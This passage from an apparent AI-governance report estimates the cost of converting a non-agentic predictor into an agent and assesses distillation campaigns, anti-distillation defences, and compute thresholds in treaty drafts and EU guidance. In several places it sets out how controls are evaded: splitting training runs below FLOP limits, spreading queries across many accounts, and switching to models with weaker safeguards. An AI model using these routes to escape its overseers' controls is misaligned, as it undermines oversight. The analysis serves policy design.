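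The most direct evidence on the step from predictor to agent comes from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia (2026). They used the same base model, whose pretraining data contained almost no records of agents at work, and fine-tuned it on 33 billion tokens chosen mainly to teach agentic behaviour. The fine-tuned model solved 57.1% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent has to fix by exploring and editing a large body of code. They give no score from before the fine-tuning, and note that such tests are unreliable on untuned models. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, the fine-tuning took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 6% of the 10²² FLOP that sixteen H100s can perform in a week. This estimate excludes the extra computation needed to handle long documents and the work of making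 the training records, many of which came from earlier agents.

Some striking results concern models that were already agents. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 355-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5 on just 78 examples of long software and research tasks, and its score on a ten-task test called AgencyBench rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The examples came to about 3.3 million tokens, so one pass over them would take less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. But GLM-4.5 had already had extensive training in tool use, the demonstrations came from GPT-5 working with doctoral students, and the ten test tasks came from the same two fields as the examples. On other tests without the tools, its average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. *LIMI* shows that redirecting an existing agent can take very little training, but it is weak evidence about how much is needed to turn a predictor into an agent.

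Reinforcement-learning runs on small agents also take little compute. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists about 288 chip-hours, or three days on four H200 chips, for an agentic run on an 8-billion-parameter model. The skill needed to set up such a run is also becoming easier to obtain. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a system for training a coding agent by reinforcement learning alone. The agents started from a minimal framework, had no internet access, and had twelve hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips for both building and training. The model that Claude Opus 5.5 trained solved 53.3% of the test tasks, against 53.9% for one trained with a published human-built recipe, and the fees for using Opus were $61.51. The starting model, GLM-4.7-Flash, is not known to be a pure predictor, so the result is better evidence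 about the expertise a converter needs than about how far training can turn a predictor into an agent.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning contributes. One view is that it mostly selects among things the model could already do. The full title of *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it "Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning". Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). So few parameters can hardly store the mathematics needed, so the model must already have had that knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Zhang and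 colleagues also cite research in which random rewards raised some base models' mathematics scores, which is hard to explain if the rewards were teaching mathematics.

DeepSeek's researchers take the other side, describing long chains of reasoning, self-checking and changes of strategy that emerged during training without any demonstrations. The formula doesn't settle the dispute. It can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives almost every text some probability, so the dispute is about how small that probability is. If an ability appears in one attempt in fifty, training can bring it out, but an ability that appears in one attempt in a trillion is, for practical purposes, new. Tests with few samples can't settle the dispute either, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two times in three.

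The evidence for selection comes mainly from mathematics, and often from small models. Long tasks with tools may be different, since an agent has to recover from errors that seldom appear in text. Singhal and colleagues found that an intermediate stage of training on 500 billion tokens, mostly of natural software data, raised the share of SWE-bench problems solved in at least one of three attempts from 72.2% to 75.0%, after identical fine-tuning. They conclude that this stage extended what the model can solve, rather than only making it more reliable. Because the extra training was prediction rather than reinforcement learning, the result suggests that prediction could supply the abilities that reinforcement learning then makes reliable. That would be a problem for exempting predictive models, since a developer could do the part of the training that takes the most compute without a cap.

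The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning is slow. In pretraining, a model receives about 3 bits of new information per token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it receives at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. On tasks that take a person an hour or more, an attempt may take a million tokens, which makes the rate a hundred times lower still. An attempt yields a full bit on average only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 37,600 attempts, each attempt yields about 0.0004 bits on average.

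Ord cautions that these are upper limits on the information received, that partial credit could raise them, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. To explain why reinforcement learning works well despite the low rate, Ord suggests that it teaches narrow skills in depth but does little for breadth.

That hypothesis fits well with the 5.6 bits in the worked example. Making a model do reliably what it already does one time in fifty takes very little information, so it matters little that reinforcement learning supplies information slowly. Suppose a converter uses 10 billion tokens on attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The million attempts convey at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is thousands of times what Morris and colleagues stored in their 13 numbers. If each attempt takes a million tokens,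 the same 10 billion tokens convey at most 10,000 bits. That might be enough to sharpen one skill, but it seems too little to teach a model to handle any long project in any field. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit because every token of a demonstration carries information. It is the natural choice for a converter who can get demonstrations.

### A worked conversion time

The cost of a reinforcement-learning run depends on how many tokens the model writes and then learns from. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For a predictor with 30 billion active parameters and 10 billion tokens of attempts, the total is

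8 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Sixteen running at that rate would finish the run in about 42 hours. Agentic training rarely comes near that rate, because chips sit idle while tools respond and the longest attempts finish. At 10% utilization, the sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and take 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. At $2.49 per H100-hour, the April 2026 price in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, the run costs about $16,600.

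The table applies the same chips, utilization and price to larger and smaller jobs. The two middle rows, on Nemotron models, are based on training that Singhal and colleagues did. The last row is a hypothetical reinforcement learning run that uses as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's original training. Supervised training usually achieves utilization above 10%, so the rows for it probably overstate the time.

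| Training | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens, 3 billion active parameters | 6 × 10²⁰ | 4 days | $4,100 |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 billion tokens, 30 billion active parameters | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 17 days | $16,600 |
| 500 billion tokens of intermediate training and 100 billion of fine-tuning, 3 billion active parameters | 1.1 × 10²² | 11 weeks | $75,000 |
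| 280 billion tokens of intermediate training and 100 billion of fine-tuning, 12 billion active parameters | 2.7 × 10²² | 28 weeks | $189,000 |
| Reinforcement learning to match DeepSeek-V3's original training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 59 years | $21 million |

The spread in the table mostly reflects the difference between a minimal agent and a frontier agent. A minimal agent can pursue a stated goal through a few dozen steps with familiar tools, though it often fails. The training in the first two rows is probably enough for that if the predictor is good and the tasks are easy to check. A frontier agent works for hours on unfamiliar problems. The fourth row describes training Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, which then solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified but only 15.7% of DeepSWE, a harder set of long tasks. Without the intermediate training, it solved 72.9% and 11.7%. Leading developers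 go well beyond this. Singhal and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder-Next's intermediate training used trillions of tokens, and Ord describes large amounts of reinforcement learning as the current way to build frontier models. A regulator who counts only a frontier agent as a conversion will get a reassuringly high cost estimate, and may miss an agent that costs little to make but can already do harm because of the knowledge in the underlying predictor.

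Conversion could take longer than 17 days for several reasons. The estimate assumes one successful run, but real projects also have failed runs, and in *RSI Arena* memory errors, storage limits and queues took up much of the agents' time. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training of all the weights needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so they can train a model with at most about 80 billion total parameters. A model with 30 billion active parameters may have several hundred billion in total. Training an adapter avoids most of this problem because the frozen original weights can be stored at one or two bytes per parameter. The estimate also excludes the time needed to prepare the tasks, tools and checks before training starts.

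The estimate could also be too long. A better-engineered system at 40% utilization would finish in a little over four days. At 10% utilization, a thousand chips would in principle need less than seven hours, though adding chips would not shorten the time an attempt spends waiting for a tool. A converter who starts with good demonstrations may need far fewer than 10 billion tokens. The calculation therefore supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is that a small, competent group would need weeks if it had the weights of a good text predictor and a supply of tasks that the group could check.

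### A predictor that scores statements

The discussion so far assumes a model that writes text, but a Scientist AI Predictor only scores statements and doesn't write actions. The formula multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that depends on reward, and the Predictor provides no old probability. A converter can supply one in three ways.

One way is to ask the Predictor what a skilled engineer with a given goal would type next. The Predictor learns from records of what people wrote, so it could estimate the probability of a particular command. Scoring every possible command is infeasible, but a small language model could propose a few dozen for the Predictor to score. This combination is already a wrapped agent, without any further training. Reinforcement learning on the small model's proposals, without changing the Predictor, would then make the agent faster and more reliable.

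Another way to convert a Predictor is to replace its output layer with one that writes text and train the whole network to use it. The inner layers should keep much of their knowledge of the world, but nobody has trained them to compose a long, coherent sequence of actions. In the nearest comparison, 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning were enough to produce a useful coding agent from base models whose training data had included almost no examples of agents at work. Those models could already write, but a Predictor may need to be trained on text first, perhaps on hundreds of billions of tokens, as in the table's middle rows. At that scale, converting a small model would take months on sixteen chips.

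The third way is to start from the Explainer, which has to produce statements and so may be closer to a text generator than the Predictor is. An exemption that covers the Predictor but doesn't address the Explainer could leave the easier starting point unguarded. None of these estimates is firm without a full-sized Predictor to test them on. The output format makes conversion less convenient, but it would be rash to rely on it to prevent conversion.

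### The objection that intelligence brings agency with it

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that its designers can keep intelligence separate from agency. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* accepts the distinction between affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, but argues that enough intelligence "can lead to the other two trivially". In its example, someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a series of steps that includes building an agent to do it. The essay also argues that a system that cannot act will do worse science, because observation alone often can't distinguish causation from correlation, and that a laboratory that lets its AI experiment would pull ahead. A reader replies in a comment that a model can take many causal assumptions from human writing, such as that causes come before their effects.

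The objection combines two claims that need different answers. One is that a sufficiently capable predictor will develop goals by itself. LawZero's answer, consequence-invariance, rests on unproven premises, but the cost of converting a predictor into an agent is not evidence against it.

The other claim is that once a predictor is capable enough, a person can easily add the goals. LawZero's researchers largely concede this for models of human text, and they propose restricting access as the remedy. If the essay is right about experiments, the predictor's owners, as well as thieves, would want to convert it, since an agent built on the same weights would do better research.

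Conversion also seems likely to take less compute as predictors improve, because more reliable steps make success on a long task more likely. At 10,000 tokens an attempt, one success on the hundred-step task takes about 376 million tokens when each step is 90% reliable, and about 27,000 when each is 99% reliable. The trend has a limit, because even a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes, which a converter would still have to train away. But an estimate of conversion time for one predictor will probably be too long for a more accurate successor, so a regulator would need a new estimate for each model it exempts.

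## Training an agent on the predictor's outputs

The conversions described so far all start with a copy of the weights. But even if a company keeps its weights secure and sells only the predictor's outputs, those outputs can give a customer much of what they need to build an agent. In distillation, the customer trains a different model (the student) on the outputs of the predictor (the teacher), and the predictor's certificate stays valid.

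The student can be any language model that the customer owns or can download. If it is already an agent, it has goals and tools, and training on the predictor's outputs adds knowledge and judgement.

### Four ways to use the answers

If the predictor writes text, the customer can fine-tune the student on the predictor's solutions to a set of problems, provided the student already writes fluently and knows most of the subject. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s and raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from about 27% to 50%. The student must already have known most of the mathematics, as in the 13-parameter experiment.

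A Scientist AI Predictor returns a probability, but the system around it can also return the intermediate statements that the Explainer proposed. Bengio and colleagues compare these statements to a chain of thought and want them to help with auditing. A student model trained on them could also learn to break a hard question into easier ones.

The answers can also serve as forecasts of what a skilled person would do next. The customer describes a situation, such as a server that has stopped responding, lists some commands, and asks how likely an experienced engineer is to type each one. The student trains on these probabilities, which contain more information than a record of one engineer's choice because they also show which alternatives were nearly as likely. The student or another program has to understand the situation well enough to put a sensible command on the list, since the predictor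 can only rank the commands it is given. A student trained this way also copies the engineer's mistakes, and the training does little to make it better than the engineer.

That ceiling disappears if the customer instead asks the predictor about results, such as how likely the server is to be running in an hour if the student types a given command. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for commands that score well. The student only has to occasionally produce an action better than its usual one. This is the wrapped agent from earlier, except that the student gradually absorbs the predictor's judgement and can eventually work without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a real case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric, making Claude the source of reward.

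The more actions the predictor scores, the more its highest score tends to be too high. Suppose 16 actions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest score will then be about 9 points too high on average. A student that trains for long on such scores learns to choose actions the predictor overrates as well as good ones, so a careful trainer would check some of the actions in the real world.

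The most ambitious use of the predictor is to simulate the environment in which the student trains. The student acts, a program lists possible results, the predictor gives each a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities and continues from there. As with any reinforcement learning, the student must be competent enough to succeed occasionally during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft to train a model to predict what happens in the game. An agent that first imitated those players and then practised only inside the model's predictions found diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of actions, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. They had the simulator's weights, which an outside customer would lack, and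 their simulator produced video rather than probabilities of statements.

Errors build up over a long simulation, as they do over a long task. A simulation also takes many queries. With 16 possible results at each step, 10,000 practice runs of 50 steps take 8 million. Fewer are needed if the teacher helps write an ordinary software environment once, because the agent can then practise in it without further queries. That requires a teacher that can write code, which a Predictor that only scores statements can't do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts of their sessions.

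### A query budget

Suppose a customer wants to train a student model on 200,000 decisions and asks the predictor to score 16 options for each. That takes 3.2 million queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day per account, the job would take 320 days on one account, or a little over three days on 100 accounts.

Learning which of 16 options is best conveys at most 4 bits, so the 200,000 decisions convey at most 800,000 bits. A reinforcement-learning run of a million pass-or-fail attempts conveys at most a million bits. The customer therefore gets nearly as much guidance as from a million attempts without carrying out any. This comparison somewhat overstates the predictor's value, because its scores are estimates rather than observed results.

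Whether 200,000 decisions are enough depends on the student. An agent that already handles tools well may need far fewer, judging by the 78 long examples that improved GLM-4.5 on tasks similar to its training. A student that has never acted would probably need demonstrations or reinforcement learning as well.

Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mathematics by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually beat distillation, but the combination beat both. Distillation increased the number of problems that the student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made those successes reliable. This would help someone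 converting a predictor into an agent for long tasks, where rewards are otherwise rare. The combined runs used models of at most 3 billion parameters and no agent tasks, so the size of the benefit for a large agent is unknown.

### Campaigns against commercial models

No Scientist AI Predictor is on sale, so the best evidence about customers who want to distill a guarded model comes from commercial language models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. All three campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, chiefly reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

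The campaigns then grew. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, 47 times the query budget in the example. At its peak, it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, enough to make all the queries in the example in just over a day.

These are one company's counts of its competitors' behaviour, and they measure how much the competitors took, not how much their models improved. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted earlier allegations about R1, and that such allegations have since resurfaced. The US government has reached conclusions similar to Anthropic's. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House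 science office, sent agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

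So far, officials have mostly issued warnings. In the April memo, they promised to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate against them, which Lawfare found underwhelming. As of mid-October, the government had put no company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Just Security argues that technical defences will not deter these companies and that sanctions are needed.

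By November, tighter controls seemed to be having some effect. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that stronger blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American rules on overseas data centres, were delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The two measures arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, but the most specific forecast concerns chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Chinese developers also continue to train on American models' output. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries a Reuters review of more than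 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing so.

### How well the defences work

Query limits are the simplest defence, but the figures from these campaigns show that they do little alone. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account. Alibaba's peak was about 860 per account per day, well under the limit of 10,000 in the example. To make the collection in the example take a year with 24,000 accounts, the company would have to limit each account to about one query every three days, which is too few for any honest forecaster. A limit becomes useful only when the company knows how many accounts belong to the same customer.

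Identity checks are meant to establish who is using a model. Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. It has published no figure for how much distillation this prevents, and the cases it has reported suggest several gaps. Proxy services that resell access have used false identities, stolen cards and the stolen credentials of legitimate companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so checking SenseTime's own accounts would not have prevented this. The checks also reduce honest users' privacy and delay their access, and people without accepted documents may lose access altogether. They would be easier to enforce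 for a predictor sold to a few hundred licensed laboratories than for a chatbot open to the public.

A company can also make the Predictor's answers less precise. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many language-model providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. A chatbot remains useful without these probabilities, but a Predictor's answer is itself a probability. Rounding to the nearest 10% leaves eleven possible answers, or at most about 3.5 bits per query, compared with about 6.7 for rounding to the nearest 1%. Even so, a distiller loses little. Someone who only wants the best of 16 options can find it with 15 yes-or-no questions about which of two is more likely to work. An engineer asking about a dam loses much more, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure and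 a one-in-a-million chance both round to zero.

Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most useful material for imitation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic considers stolen transcripts less useful as a result. However, Javaheri and colleagues found that a student model trained on the full reasoning lost most of its advantage over one trained with the help of summaries after both went on to reinforcement learning. The equivalent for Scientist AI would be to withhold the Explainer's statements. This would not hinder a customer who only wants scores, and it would deprive honest users of their main way to check an answer.

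Researchers have also tried altering the text to make it bad training material. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues shift the teacher's sampling towards words that are plausible for the teacher but that a small stand-in student would learn badly from. A single setting controls the strength of this shift. Libon and colleagues report that the method cut a student's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. That result assumes that the distiller asks each question once. When they allowed more queries per question, the student's accuracy fell by only a few percent at the weaker settings. Honest users also have to ask again when they get a wrong answer.

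Later training weakens the effect further. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students that had trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as those that had trained on unaltered text. Only the version that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86% did lasting harm to students. They judge that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports other drawbacks, including extra computation for every answer and reasoning that switches into another language partway through. It proposes a small adapter trained in advance to do the same job. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead rewrites the reasoning so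 that people can still follow it but students learn less. This reduced the performance of students with up to 32 billion parameters. Libon and colleagues list it among the defences whose designers tested them only against a distiller who asks each question once and doesn't process the answers.

Another reason to avoid this approach with an honest predictor is that its answers are probabilities, and the only way to spoil a probability is to report a false one. The scaffold could do this without changing the weights, but customers would then be paying for forecasts the company had deliberately made worse, and inspectors who queried the system could not tell a deliberate error from a fault in training. Small random errors would also tend to average out over thousands of training examples, but a doctor who asked only once would still get a false probability.

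The remaining option is to detect accounts that act together, which Javaheri and colleagues consider the most promising direction. A single query rarely reveals a distiller, but tens of thousands of near-identical queries from hundreds of accounts do, especially if the accounts share payment methods or send their traffic at the same times. Anthropic used such signs to identify MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This is the clearest success among the published cases, but MiniMax had already made many of its exchanges, and banning its accounts could not recover them. Javaheri and colleagues think existing systems probably recognise campaigns only in hindsight. Tests that trace a student model to its teacher detect distillation even later.

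The queries in the example arrive in groups of 16 that describe the same situation and differ only in the proposed action. This pattern would be easy to recognise, but a hospital comparing 16 treatments would produce it too, so the company would have to record customers' queries, investigate heavy users and accept some false alarms. Of these defences, monitoring queries fits a predictor best because it leaves the answers accurate, but it works only if someone can check queries across all accounts and stop service quickly.

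### Would the Scientist AI guardrail stop it?

The Scientist AI guardrail would block some of these queries. It should withhold an answer about producing a toxin whether the person asking wants the toxin or a training example. Some evidence suggests that blocking a subject works. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, gave up trying to distill hacking skills from Anthropic's model Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

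However, most of what an agent needs to learn is harmless to ask about. The questions in the example are about restarting a server, and a student model that learns to do this can apply the skill to other tasks. Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a student develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

The guardrail also evaluates one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues define an answer's risk with the rule for every other query held fixed. Suppose the designated harm is the creation of a forbidden agent, and the Predictor correctly infers what the customer is doing. A student trained on 3,199,999 answers would be practically identical to one trained on 3.2 million, so withholding any one answer would do almost nothing to prevent the harm. Under this definition of risk, the guardrail would therefore be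 correct to release each answer.

This is why Bengio and colleagues leave designers to check the risk of the whole deployment separately. They suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the answers released, or keeping a running total of the risk. Suppose designers accept a total increase of 1 in the log-odds of an event that otherwise has a 1% chance, which would raise the chance to about 2.7%. Divided equally among 3.2 million answers, this lets each answer raise the probability by about three in a billion. No predictor could reliably estimate so small a difference, and answers to honest customers would use up the same allowance. If the limit were instead 0.001 in log-odds per answer, and the increases really did accumulate, fewer than 10,000 answers could raise the chance of harm from 1% to 99%.

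It might be more workable to judge access itself. Before accepting a customer, the scaffold could estimate how likely the designated harm is if the customer receives 3.2 million answers on server repair, and how likely it is if the customer receives none. The same formula applies, and the difference might now be large enough to measure. Bengio and colleagues don't develop this version, and it would require knowing which queries come from the same customer. If the customer divided the work among 24,000 false accounts, each account would receive only about 130 answers, and the difference might again be too small to measure.

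## Deciding which modifications end the exemption

A regulator who exempts a predictor has to specify in advance which changes will end the exemption. Most changes to a finished model are routine, such as compressing it to run more cheaply, updating it or adapting it to a customer's field. An exemption that ended with every routine change would be of little use, but one that survived every change would also cover the engineer's copy that learned to break into networks.

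The regulator could end the exemption after any change, after changes that use more than a set amount of computation, or after training with a forbidden objective. It could also apply the original predictor's duties to every model made from it.

### What each rule would catch

A rule that ends the exemption after any change would be the easiest to check. Inspectors would only have to compare the hash of a company's file with the certified one. Nobody would have to judge what a change was for, so a company would gain nothing by describing a conversion as maintenance. But the hash also changes when an engineer saves the same numbers in another file format. The regulator would soon receive many requests to approve harmless changes and might start approving them without much scrutiny. To cover adapters, the rule would have to include any trained weights that run alongside the original, and it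 would still not cover a new model distilled from the original.

A compute limit also gives a clear answer, and does so before training starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance and that outsiders can check the figure by monitoring chips. It also says that the effect of post-training on capability is uncertain. That uncertainty is a serious weakness here because conversion is post-training. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. If conversion followed that trend, a run that takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP today would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ in three years, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit. Unless the limit applies to a running total, a trainer can also avoid it by splitting one large conversion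 into several small ones.

A rule based on the training objective most closely matches the reason for granting the exemption. It would end the exemption when training favours a model for the effects of its outputs, or teaches it to imitate agents chosen for their success. A model could keep its exemption after further training towards fixed answers, since this does not necessarily undermine the safety argument. However, inspectors can check the objective only from training records, so the rule depends on companies declaring each training run.

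The objective rule also permits honest training that makes a later conversion more effective, such as the extra prediction training that helped the agent built by Singhal and colleagues. A company could do a great deal of this training without losing its exemption.

Under an inheritance rule, whoever makes a derivative takes on the original developer's duties, such as reporting, inspection and secure storage. A developer can't avoid them by passing the weights to a subsidiary or putting the change in an adapter. Some open-source licences similarly require modified versions to carry the same terms. But the derivative must not inherit the exemption, or an agent made from an exempted predictor would also be exempt.

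The rule also needs a limit on which models count as descendants of the predictor. If a weather service publishes the predictor's forecasts and other companies' models train on that web page, those models have technically trained on the predictor's outputs. A cut-off based on the number of answers would not work well, because 1,000 worked solutions were enough in the *s1* experiment and many ordinary customers would collect more than that. A better test would be whether the trainer gathered the answers in order to train a model. The regulator could require every customer's contract to forbid gathering answers for that purpose without permission.

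### The gap in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a compute limit would do in practice. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training means any run after pretraining, as well as any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Article IV sets these limits:

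- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training runs.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, it bans post-training runs.
- Above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to report a run beforehand and provide the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the facility, must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without oversight or approval.

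The conversion estimated earlier takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the amount at which reporting starts. It uses sixteen H100 chips, and the draft's chip monitoring covers only larger clusters. A company could therefore train a predictor with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a carve-out, with inspectors present, and an engineer could then turn a copy into an agent in two or three weeks without telling anyone. Neither article requires successive runs on the same weights to be added together, so a larger conversion might pass as several small ones, although inspectors could argue that the stages form a single run.

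Other parts of the treaty might apply to the engineer, but not reliably. Article I commits countries not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and a government could decide that a conversion does this. Article VIII, in a version of the treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, but an engineer who follows a published recipe has not improved any method.

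These limits make more sense for the models that Scher and colleagues had in mind. They observe that models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. They intend the cap on post-training for models older than the treaty, many of which anyone can already download. Since nobody can stop people from using those models, the draft aims only to prevent large modifications. Neither reason applies to a new predictor trained under a carve-out, because it has the knowledge gained from a training run that the ban would otherwise prohibit, and its weights need not be public.

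The carve-out itself is the natural place to close the gap. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the executive council for each one, in place of the veto in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under either version, each carve-out is a separate decision, so the treaty's officials could add the missing condition on later use of the weights, along these lines:

> This permission covers the training run described in the application. Nobody may train the resulting weights further, train other weights to run with them, or collect their outputs to train another model, regardless of the amount of computation, unless the attached list allows it or the technical body approves it in writing.

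The condition would conflict with another paragraph of Article IV, which lets anyone conduct small runs without approval. The company that applied for the carve-out would have accepted the condition, but a second company that obtained a copy of the weights could rely on the general permission. To remove the conflict, negotiators would have to word that paragraph so that it excludes weights trained under a carve-out.

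The condition also has to specify what happens after a breach. Scher and colleagues designed their framework to prevent training, and they note that controls on running models would be more invasive. Withdrawing permission for a training run has no effect once the run is over, so the exemption would have to require anyone holding a converted copy to stop running it, report it and delete it under inspection.

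### How existing laws treat modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, address when a modified model brings new duties. When a company trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, with the same continuing duties. When someone else modifies the model, that person becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That third is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models in the Act's systemic-risk class and 3 × 10²² for others.

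For a predictor trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 400 times the computation estimated for the conversion. The threshold rises with the computation used to train the original model, so the rule would allow larger conversions of predictors that took more training. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that a consultation draft set the threshold at around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the conversion would have fallen just below even that.

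The Commission chose a high threshold for modifications to spare small developers the full duties of a provider. Its *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will not trigger those duties, and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. If this threshold is too high, some developers who modify models will avoid documentation and risk assessments. The same mistake in an exemption for predictive models would let someone build an agent that the law forbids.

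The guidelines would also favour a converter who used distillation. They count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the teacher model. A student model trained on the predictor's answers could therefore count as small, however large the predictor was.

The guidelines' procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification is a more useful precedent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the systemic-risk class, but the provider can argue otherwise and bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially. If a regulator exempted a predictor because its training was consequence-invariant, converting it into an agent would change that fact, however little computation the conversion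 used. The grounds for contesting the classification would suit predictors less well than the procedure, because the guidelines steer providers towards showing that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the owner of a very strong predictor could not do.

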